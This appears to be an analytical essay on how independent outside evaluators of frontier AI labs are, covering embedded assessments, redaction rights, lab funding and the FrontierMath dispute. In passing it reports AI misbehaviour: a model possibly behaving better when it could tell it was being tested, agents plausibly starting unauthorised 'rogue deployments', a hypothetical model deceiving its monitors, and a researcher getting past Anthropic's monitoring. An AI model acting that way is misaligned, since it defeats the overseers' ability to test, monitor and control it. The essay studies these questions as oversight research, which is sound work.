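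### Open-weight models and public computing

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. The developer can't revoke a copy that a researcher already has, change it secretly or read the researcher's prompts. Another team can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Open-weight models are enough for much basic research, including work on models' internal activity. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* reports that some people who examine their own devices have moved to open-weight models since the blocks began.

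Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, usually by some months of progress. In June 2026, the best open-weight model scored 44 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 56 for Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest closed model then available. This gap matters little for studying how models store facts, but a great deal for studying dangers that appear first in the most capable systems.

Researchers also need computers, and a large open-weight model might need a server with eight high-end Nvidia H100 chips. A week on that server would cost about $3,400 at the $2.50 per chip-hour that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* assumes. Publicly funded computing could cover such bills without giving a lab any say, although researchers would then depend on whoever allocates the machines. The need is greatest where money is scarce, as in Africa, where Adan and colleagues cite a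 United Nations estimate that only 5 percent of AI specialists have adequate computing resources.

They also examined twelve AI evaluation projects concerned with Africa, and found that those controlling a test's design but not its infrastructure were at most partly independent. The sample is small, and the result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to keep testing without anyone else's approval. The finding is still a good reason to fund computers as well as researchers.

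Even unlimited public computing would not give researchers access to a closed model's weights. Experiments on DeepSeek's weights may suggest what to look for in Claude, but they can't show how well Anthropic's filters work. They also can't reveal anything about Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without its public safeguards, which outsiders can test only if Anthropic gives them access.

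## Access to unreleased models and company offices

Labs have let a few outside organizations test unreleased models since GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023. Evaluators have since gained longer visits, more documents and more freedom to publish. But the labs still grant this access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

### Pilots, not audits

METR tried out early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. After some confusion about its role, METR described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and said it should not be considered an audit of either model. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to share its findings outside the labs. Nobody formally expected the findings to affect release decisions, and METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

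Under terms like these, the public cannot tell whether an evaluator that stays silent found no problems or found some and had no right to mention them.

Testing before release later became routine. When Future of Life Institute (2025) asked OpenAI who had tested its o3 model, the company named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. OpenAI had given these testers early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. It also arranged outside tests of GPT-5's ability to deceive, hack and plan laboratory work, among other things.

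The tests could still be very short. In 2026, Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) on only two of them. A longer test would not address Apollo's objection to testing only finished models. Apollo also argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can test by sending prompts to an API.

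Even limited access brings obligations. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its outputs. METR's staff may not comment on labs based on non-public information. They can make specific points that public sources support, but METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements about the labs outside official communications. It also warns them that saying they lack access to something can reveal what they do have access to.

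A lab could hardly share an unreleased model without precautions like these. But the precautions leave some of the people who know most about the labs less free to talk about them than people who have only public information.

### Reviewing the labs' own risk reports

In October 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models themselves that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could comment on what Anthropic planned to redact. It also asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

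Anthropic revised its report several times during METR's review. The revisions probably improved the report, but they also meant that METR was partly reviewing the results of its own advice. Checking one's own work is one of the SEC's four warning signs for auditors.

METR (2026) dealt with this problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the original draft and a revised one separately, and advised readers to use its review of the original. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it thought the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests because it could tell it was being tested. METR had also noticed some minor misbehavior that those tests missed. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

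In May, METR (2026) criticized a different report more harshly. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Much of Anthropic's evidence was not public, including internal test suites and a survey of how its staff used the models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR had not considered whether Anthropic was right to keep this evidence out of the report.

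### The Frontier Risk Report

METR has also assessed whole companies. METR (2025) announced a plan to review each developer's risk of losing control of its AI systems and to combine the results into regular public reports on the industry. The pilot ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May.

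The companies gave METR access to their internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and other non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust.

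None of the companies could veto the public report, which was an improvement over some earlier arrangements that required METR to submit its evaluation reports to companies for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

The companies could, however, withdraw for any reason before approving the use of their non-public information, and METR would not reveal that they had left. A lab could therefore read a damning private report about itself and leave. The public report would then describe the less worrying labs and look like a survey of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

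The option to withdraw could matter even if no company used it, because METR wanted all four companies in the report and knew about the option while writing each private report.

The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not flag these redactions.

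In explaining why it accepted such terms, METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR stood by its conclusions, but in some cases it held back an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

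These admissions are unusually direct evidence that dependence on labs changed what an evaluator published. If METR had not needed the companies' goodwill, it would presumably have contested more redactions, and some details would probably have reached the public. The dropped claims are harder to interpret, because any careful author would cut a claim that is both weak and irrelevant. It would be more troubling if METR had kept equally weak claims that flattered a company, but nothing in its account suggests this.

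METR's admissions don't establish that it is less independent than evaluators that have admitted nothing, because an evaluator with the same relationships would look more independent if it disclosed less.

### Evaluators in the office

In METR's first embedded assessment, one researcher worked for three weeks in March 2026 and got past Anthropic's monitoring software. An Anthropic employee had suggested the collaboration, separately from the pilot for the Frontier Risk Report. METR described one of the flaws the researcher found as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

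METR and Redwood spent six days inside OpenAI in July and August for the Hugging Face investigation. They had much less freedom than the METR researcher had at Anthropic. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They worked from datasets that OpenAI supplied, and had to ask how OpenAI had put them together. They also requested a fuller set of transcripts to fill some of the gaps. Because they had so much material, they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

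In September, two chief executives promised far more access. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on every frontier company to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, whatever other companies did. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on September 12, promising independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, expressed general support for the idea.

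Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. The comparison makes his proposal look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR would have.

Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which Anthropic says they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company could arguably keep it by hiring someone to test its models through an API.

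Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. It gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, but could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reported that the METR team could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and had begun talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

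### The November report and its redactions

METR's November 5 report on Anthropic was a test of these publication terms, although work on it began two months before the October announcement. Between August 12 and October 29, METR kept a team at Anthropic that put in the hours of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. This amounted to roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with three in March. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

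METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

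Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing these conclusions, but it redacted most of METR's best evidence. METR quoted the company as saying that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

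Readers can still follow part of the argument because METR published its analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores. METR found that the scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4.

Readers cannot check how METR weighed these numbers against the rest of what it saw. This matters more because the redacted evidence was unclear. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. A skeptical economist, for example, might have read the same evidence quite differently. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing, which would be alarming if true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating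 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic's redactions affected this finding.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is respectable. Details of how a leading lab uses AI to speed up its research could easily help its rivals, and safety researchers fear a faster race between labs. But outsiders must take the reason on trust, because only someone who has seen the redacted passages can judge how much they would have helped a competitor.

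There is also some evidence that Anthropic did not use its redaction right to hide embarrassing findings. On the same day, METR published a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version of that report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR also had access to a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

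METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low in mid-July, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's private statements differed from its public ones, and no outsider could have discovered this difference through an API. Anthropic could have tried to keep it out of print, since the private statements were non-public information, but it evidently didn't insist.

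### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. Three are evaluators that had already worked with OpenAI or on its models. The fourth, Goodfire, is a company specializing in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

| Organization | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
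|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and contact with some researchers |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Access to model internals, for analysis on Goodfire's platform |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
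| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar faults | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

The agreements cover important subjects, including some material that labs have rarely shared before. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, and has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI for another assessment of its monitoring. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

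Transluce's access to OpenAI falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* takes employee-like access to mean roughly what a lab gives its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable. OpenAI had to approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. The team will have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant any requests to see more. However, Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

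The limits on talking to employees may matter even more. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches them, they have to inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

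*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* helps explain why a lab might want such a rule. Employees may tell an evaluator things over lunch that they would never put in a document, including concerns they haven't raised with management. Some of what they say could be a trade secret, and some could end up in court, as happened when an American judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. These are real risks for OpenAI. But evaluators most need to meet employees with unreported concerns, and those employees are unlikely to come forward if OpenAI will hear about it first.

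OpenAI's embedded assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The company told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but thought the agreements clearly fell short of Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI had presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning what Altman had said in September. Judging by the published terms, OpenAI has probably kept the accord but has not yet kept Altman's pledge, though it may intend these pilots as a first step toward doing so.

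Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models' safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that a lab might still want to buy has a conflict of interest when it assesses that lab.

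### Whether OpenAI can remove unfavorable evidence

According to Apollo, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the November agreements let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Some coverage has instead suggested that OpenAI may withhold evidence that reflects badly on it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact material because it is confidential, but not because it is embarrassing. This rule puts very few limits on what OpenAI can ask to redact, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential. If Apollo found transcripts in which a model tries to deceive its monitors, for example, they would almost certainly be confidential, so OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove them.

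The rule about unfavorable findings is still worth having. It should protect Apollo's conclusions, though not its evidence, and it gives Apollo grounds to object if OpenAI starts treating unfavorable evidence as confidential much more often than favorable evidence. Apollo may also explain publicly how redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce's published terms allow OpenAI to request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and include no explicit rule about unfavorable findings. However, Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

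Two other terms could be more restrictive than the redaction right. Under one, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo would need to find a record of this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

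Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This rule applies to favorable and unfavorable results alike, so it cannot bias the published results the way selective redaction could. But it keeps the public from seeing results about the models for which embedded access is most useful, since outsiders can run at least some tests on released models themselves.

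OpenAI's management cannot keep these findings from the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, because Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This safeguard is of little use unless the committee is willing to overrule the company's executives.

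### What evaluators gain and what they could lose

Embedded access produces better evidence, but it also gives the labs more to take away. When METR tested models through a private API, a lab that withdrew access would have stopped that test and perhaps prevented the next one. METR now has staff who have spent months learning how Anthropic works, and much of that knowledge would be useless anywhere else. A quarrel could also affect METR's own research and engineering, which also use the access and tokens that companies provide for evaluations.

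The record so far gives some grounds for optimism. METR published substantial criticisms of Anthropic in March and said in May that one of Anthropic's reports did not support its conclusion. Anthropic responded by expanding METR's access. Anthropic also announced the arrangement so publicly that ending it would be embarrassing.

However, this is only one evaluator and one lab, and METR agreed with Anthropic in both March and November that the catastrophic risk it had assessed was low. Nobody knows how a lab would treat an embedded evaluator that concluded the risk was high and advised the lab to stop training a model worth billions of dollars.

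A lab can also end an outside organization's access by not renewing it after a pilot. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. OpenAI has the right to see Transluce's report on the pilot before publication, and may well have read it by the time it decides how much access to offer next.

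## Money paid by the labs themselves

OpenAI will cover the computing costs of Transluce's pilot and provide devices and workspace, but Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for the work. Many other outside groups do take lab money, and the control it gives a lab depends largely on what the money is for.

A lab that pays for an evaluation chooses the evaluators, agrees with them on the subject and decides whether to hire them again. A lab that commissions a dataset or benchmark may also own the result and see the answers. Research grants give a lab less control, because it can favor certain topics and people but usually can't direct the work once it has paid. Money from a foundation tied to a lab may come with no conditions, but the lab's influence depends largely on whether the same people run both.

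### Fees for evaluations

When Apollo Research became a company in January 2026, it set up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an evaluator that relies on their fees can't easily replace a lost client. Selling monitoring software, which any business that uses agents might buy, could make Apollo less dependent on the labs, but it also gives Apollo an interest in persuading people that agents need monitoring.

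Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is much larger. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the partnership, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, while saying that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet.

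The two companies also do other business together. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group built around Claude, along with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025).

Accenture's size protects it to some extent. Its revenue is around $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic paid it the whole $1 billion in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent, far below the 10 or 15 percent that raises concern in other fields. But percentages for a whole firm can mislead, because a client that provides little of the firm's revenue can still matter a great deal to the office that does the work. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was a very important client for Andersen's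 Houston office, which did the work. Andersen still approved accounts that turned out to be badly wrong. Anthropic may be a similarly important client for Faculty.

The joint business is probably a bigger problem than the fees. If Faculty concluded that Claude was unsafe, its parent company, Accenture, would have to explain to its clients why it was installing Claude for them. The SEC treats an interest shared with the client as a warning sign, and it bars auditors from most direct business relationships with the companies they audit. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, the test for individual staff is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). Many outsiders would trust Accenture's assessments less after reading about the joint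 business group, however honest Faculty's staff are.

Goodfire has ties to two rival labs. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. It also described Goodfire as backed by Anthropic. OpenAI is therefore a possible buyer of Goodfire, and Anthropic is an investor that would benefit if OpenAI looked bad. There is no reason to expect these conflicts to cancel out. A rule that only stopped evaluators from owning shares in labs would not cover either of them.

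### When a lab chooses its own assessor

Kalkar and colleagues compare paid AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. This gave agencies that wanted repeat business a reason to grade generously. Investors relied on the grades and lost heavily when borrowers defaulted on the mortgages behind the securities.

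A lab can end up paying a lenient evaluator even if it never deliberately looks for one. Suppose a lab pays $3 million a year for an assessment of its newest model, and half of its models have a serious problem. It can hire a strict evaluator, which reports 80 percent of serious problems, or a lenient one, which reports 40 percent. Neither reports problems that don't exist. The lab keeps its evaluator after a clean report and switches after a bad one, perhaps because bad reports lead to arguments about methods.

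The strict evaluator gives a bad report in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent of its years, and the lenient one in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent. In the long run, the lab must switch away from each of them equally often, so:

strict evaluator's share × 0.4 = lenient evaluator's share × 0.2

The lenient evaluator therefore gets twice as many contracts.

| | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problems it reports | 80% | 40% |
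| Chance of a bad report in a year | 40% | 20% |
| Long-run share of contracts | One third | Two thirds |
| Average income per year | $1 million | $2 million |

Together, the evaluators report about 53 percent of the serious problems. If someone else had assigned them by a yearly coin toss, the figure would have been 60 percent.

Both evaluators also have a financial incentive to report fewer problems. If the strict evaluator reported only 40 percent of serious problems, the two would share the contracts equally, and the strict evaluator's average income would rise from $1 million to $1.5 million a year. The lenient evaluator could then regain its lead by reporting even fewer.

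A lab that wants people to believe its reports can have a good reason to hire the strict evaluator instead. After a clean report from the strict evaluator, there is a 17 percent chance that the model has a serious problem, compared with 38 percent after a clean report from the lenient one. Customers and regulators who knew this would have reason to trust the strict evaluator's clean reports more, but outsiders can rarely tell how many problems an evaluator misses.

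The same calculation applies if the lab offers access instead of money, so refusing fees does not solve the problem while labs choose who gets access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This slightly exaggerates, since government institutes also test models, but companies take part in those tests voluntarily too. Labs don't have to behave like the one in the example. Anthropic, for instance, gave METR more access after METR had criticized it.

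### What fees can buy

Defenders of fees can reply that donations have never paid for evaluation on the scale the industry now needs. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest at least $2 billion over five years, about 28 times METR's recent $71 million in commitments. Fees can also grow as more models need testing, whereas evaluators have to persuade donors to give more. Apollo Research, which became a company partly so it could operate at a larger scale, argued that safety research and tools were drastically behind what the risks required.

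This is a serious argument, but it is more persuasive about scale than about expertise. Anthropic expects Accenture's extensive knowledge of how large businesses use AI to help with evaluations. But METR found non-obvious flaws in Anthropic's monitoring while it was funded by donations, so donors can evidently pay for expertise, though only in small amounts. The need for scale also doesn't show that each lab should choose the evaluator it pays, because labs could pay into a common fund that someone else controls.

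### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over commissioned work concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that Epoch AI developed for OpenAI. A benchmark loses most of its value if a company can train its models on the answers, so it matters who can see them.

Epoch published FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On December 20, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that the model had solved about 25 percent of the benchmark's problems, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

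Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying. In January 2025, after someone complained about this on the forum LessWrong, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. Epoch had told some contributors that a lab was providing money, but it hadn't done so systematically or named the lab. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

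He also disclosed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. This holdout set would let Epoch check whether a model did much worse on problems whose solutions its developer had never seen.

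When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. This doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had since updated the problems. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. But when OpenAI announced its score, outsiders had little basis for judging it, because the funding was secret and the promise was unwritten.

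The contract affected the contributors most directly. Mathematicians who would have refused to help OpenAI, or would have wanted assurances about training first, never got to make that choice. This was a failure of independence even if nobody changed any of the problems, because OpenAI's preference determined what Epoch could tell people about its own work.

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to be clearer with contributors from the start about who was paying for their work and who could see it. It now commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access agreements, though it may leave engagements worth less than $30,000 off its public list. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable, and it prefers projects whose results it can release. It also aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidizing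 its clients.

Epoch AI has continued to work with OpenAI and lists two commissions from it in 2026: a data audit of FrontierMath and a verifier for a newer collection of unsolved problems. Google DeepMind has also paid Epoch to test a mathematical assistant on FrontierMath. Selling to competing labs makes Epoch less dependent on any one of them, but it also gives Epoch several clients who care how their models score.

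### Research grants

In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The fund supports outside research, including tests for dangerous capabilities. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran it with advice from a committee that included independent experts and people from AI companies. After Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum took over.

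Pooling the money makes it harder for any one lab to punish a researcher, because the other labs can keep the fund going. Pooling gives less protection against preferences that all the labs share. For example, a researcher who wanted to study whether the whole industry should slow down might reasonably doubt that an industry body would fund the work.

OpenAI has also run grant programs. In December 2023, it and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for research on aligning AI systems more capable than humans. Academic groups, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for fellowships worth $150,000. OpenAI chose the recipients and suggested topics, including interpretability and ways for weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Its own Superalignment team, which it dissolved in May 2024, was already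 studying both.

The suggested topics were good, and many researchers would have chosen them anyway. But a large grant program can shift a small field toward the sponsor's view of the problem without interfering in any project. A student who spends a year on a question a lab favors also becomes better qualified to work on it there.

OpenAI's more recent $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project gives the company less influence over the research, because Britain's AI Security Institute selects the projects. OpenAI can still decide whether to contribute again, but a researcher whose project embarrasses OpenAI doesn't have to ask it for a renewal.

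Late in 2025, OpenAI introduced a separate $2 million program for research on harms from AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that some observers welcomed it, while others called it "grantwashing". The critics feared that small grants would create conflicts of interest for researchers and prevent more independent work while the largest risks went unstudied. The worry about conflicts is reasonable, but $2 million is too little to create them for more than a few research groups.

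### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could have much more influence. In January 2026, its assets were worth roughly $130 billion, mostly because it owned 26 percent of OpenAI's business. It has formal authority over the company, and all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. It has pledged $25 billion to health and what it calls "technical solutions to AI resilience".

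The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little of its assets so far. Its first large round of grants, in December 2025, distributed $40.5 million to more than 200 nonprofits, mainly for civic engagement, AI literacy and workforce training. That was about 0.03 percent of its assets, and the $1 billion it planned to spend in 2026 is less than 1 percent. Most large American foundations must pay out 5 percent a year, which would be $6.5 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but the rule doesn't apply to it because it is legally a public charity.

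The early grants seem to have come with few conditions. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, received $450,000 for general support. Its director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the only restrictions on its advocacy were the standard ones for charities, and that it would stay in Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that had criticized the company's restructuring. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because PICO doesn't evaluate OpenAI's models and it is still early to judge how the foundation treats grantees who keep criticizing the company.

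During its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including members of the coalition, for internal communications about their organizing and funding. OpenAI was looking for ties to Musk, but members of the coalition saw the subpoenas as intimidation.

OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, has presented the foundation's stake in the company as an advantage, because the company's success will give the foundation more to spend on charity. This may be true for grants to hospitals, but the stake creates a conflict of interest when the foundation funds safety research, since a finding that delays a profitable model could also reduce the foundation's assets. An evaluator that took the foundation's money to assess OpenAI would be working for a part-owner of the company, and the foundation and the company have nearly the same directors.

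When nonprofit health insurers in California became for-profit companies in the 1990s, the state's conversion deals put their charitable assets into new foundations, such as the California Endowment, with boards separate from the companies'. The OpenAI Foundation kept its assets, but its board is not separate from OpenAI's. Its critics in the coalition also want it to diversify its investments, partly in case the value of AI companies collapses. Diversification would make its grants less sensitive to OpenAI's share price, but the same directors would still decide who receives them.

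## Donations from people and funds that hold lab shares

The OpenAI Foundation owns part of a lab, and nearly all its directors also sit on the lab's board. Much of the other private money for AI safety comes from donors with looser ties, including technology investors who bought into a lab early and, increasingly, people who work at one. A lab can't cancel these donors' grants, but how much they can give depends partly on the lab's value. The donors decide which outside groups get the money.

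| Source of the money | How it reaches outside groups | Known recipients in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety |
| Jaan Tallinn | Personal gifts, a donor-advised fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Epoch AI, Redwood Research, SaferAI |
| Anthropic's founders | Undecided | None named |
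| Anthropic's staff | Often donor-advised funds, with matching shares from Anthropic | Mostly not public |
| Anthropic itself | The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | None announced |

### The established funders

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Tuna, launched Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, began by deciding where this money should go. It now also advises other donors, but Moskovitz is still its biggest funder. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including global health, animal welfare and AI safety, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

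In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. The grant came with no shares, but it gave Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money, because it hoped to influence how OpenAI approached safety. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later founded Anthropic with five others.

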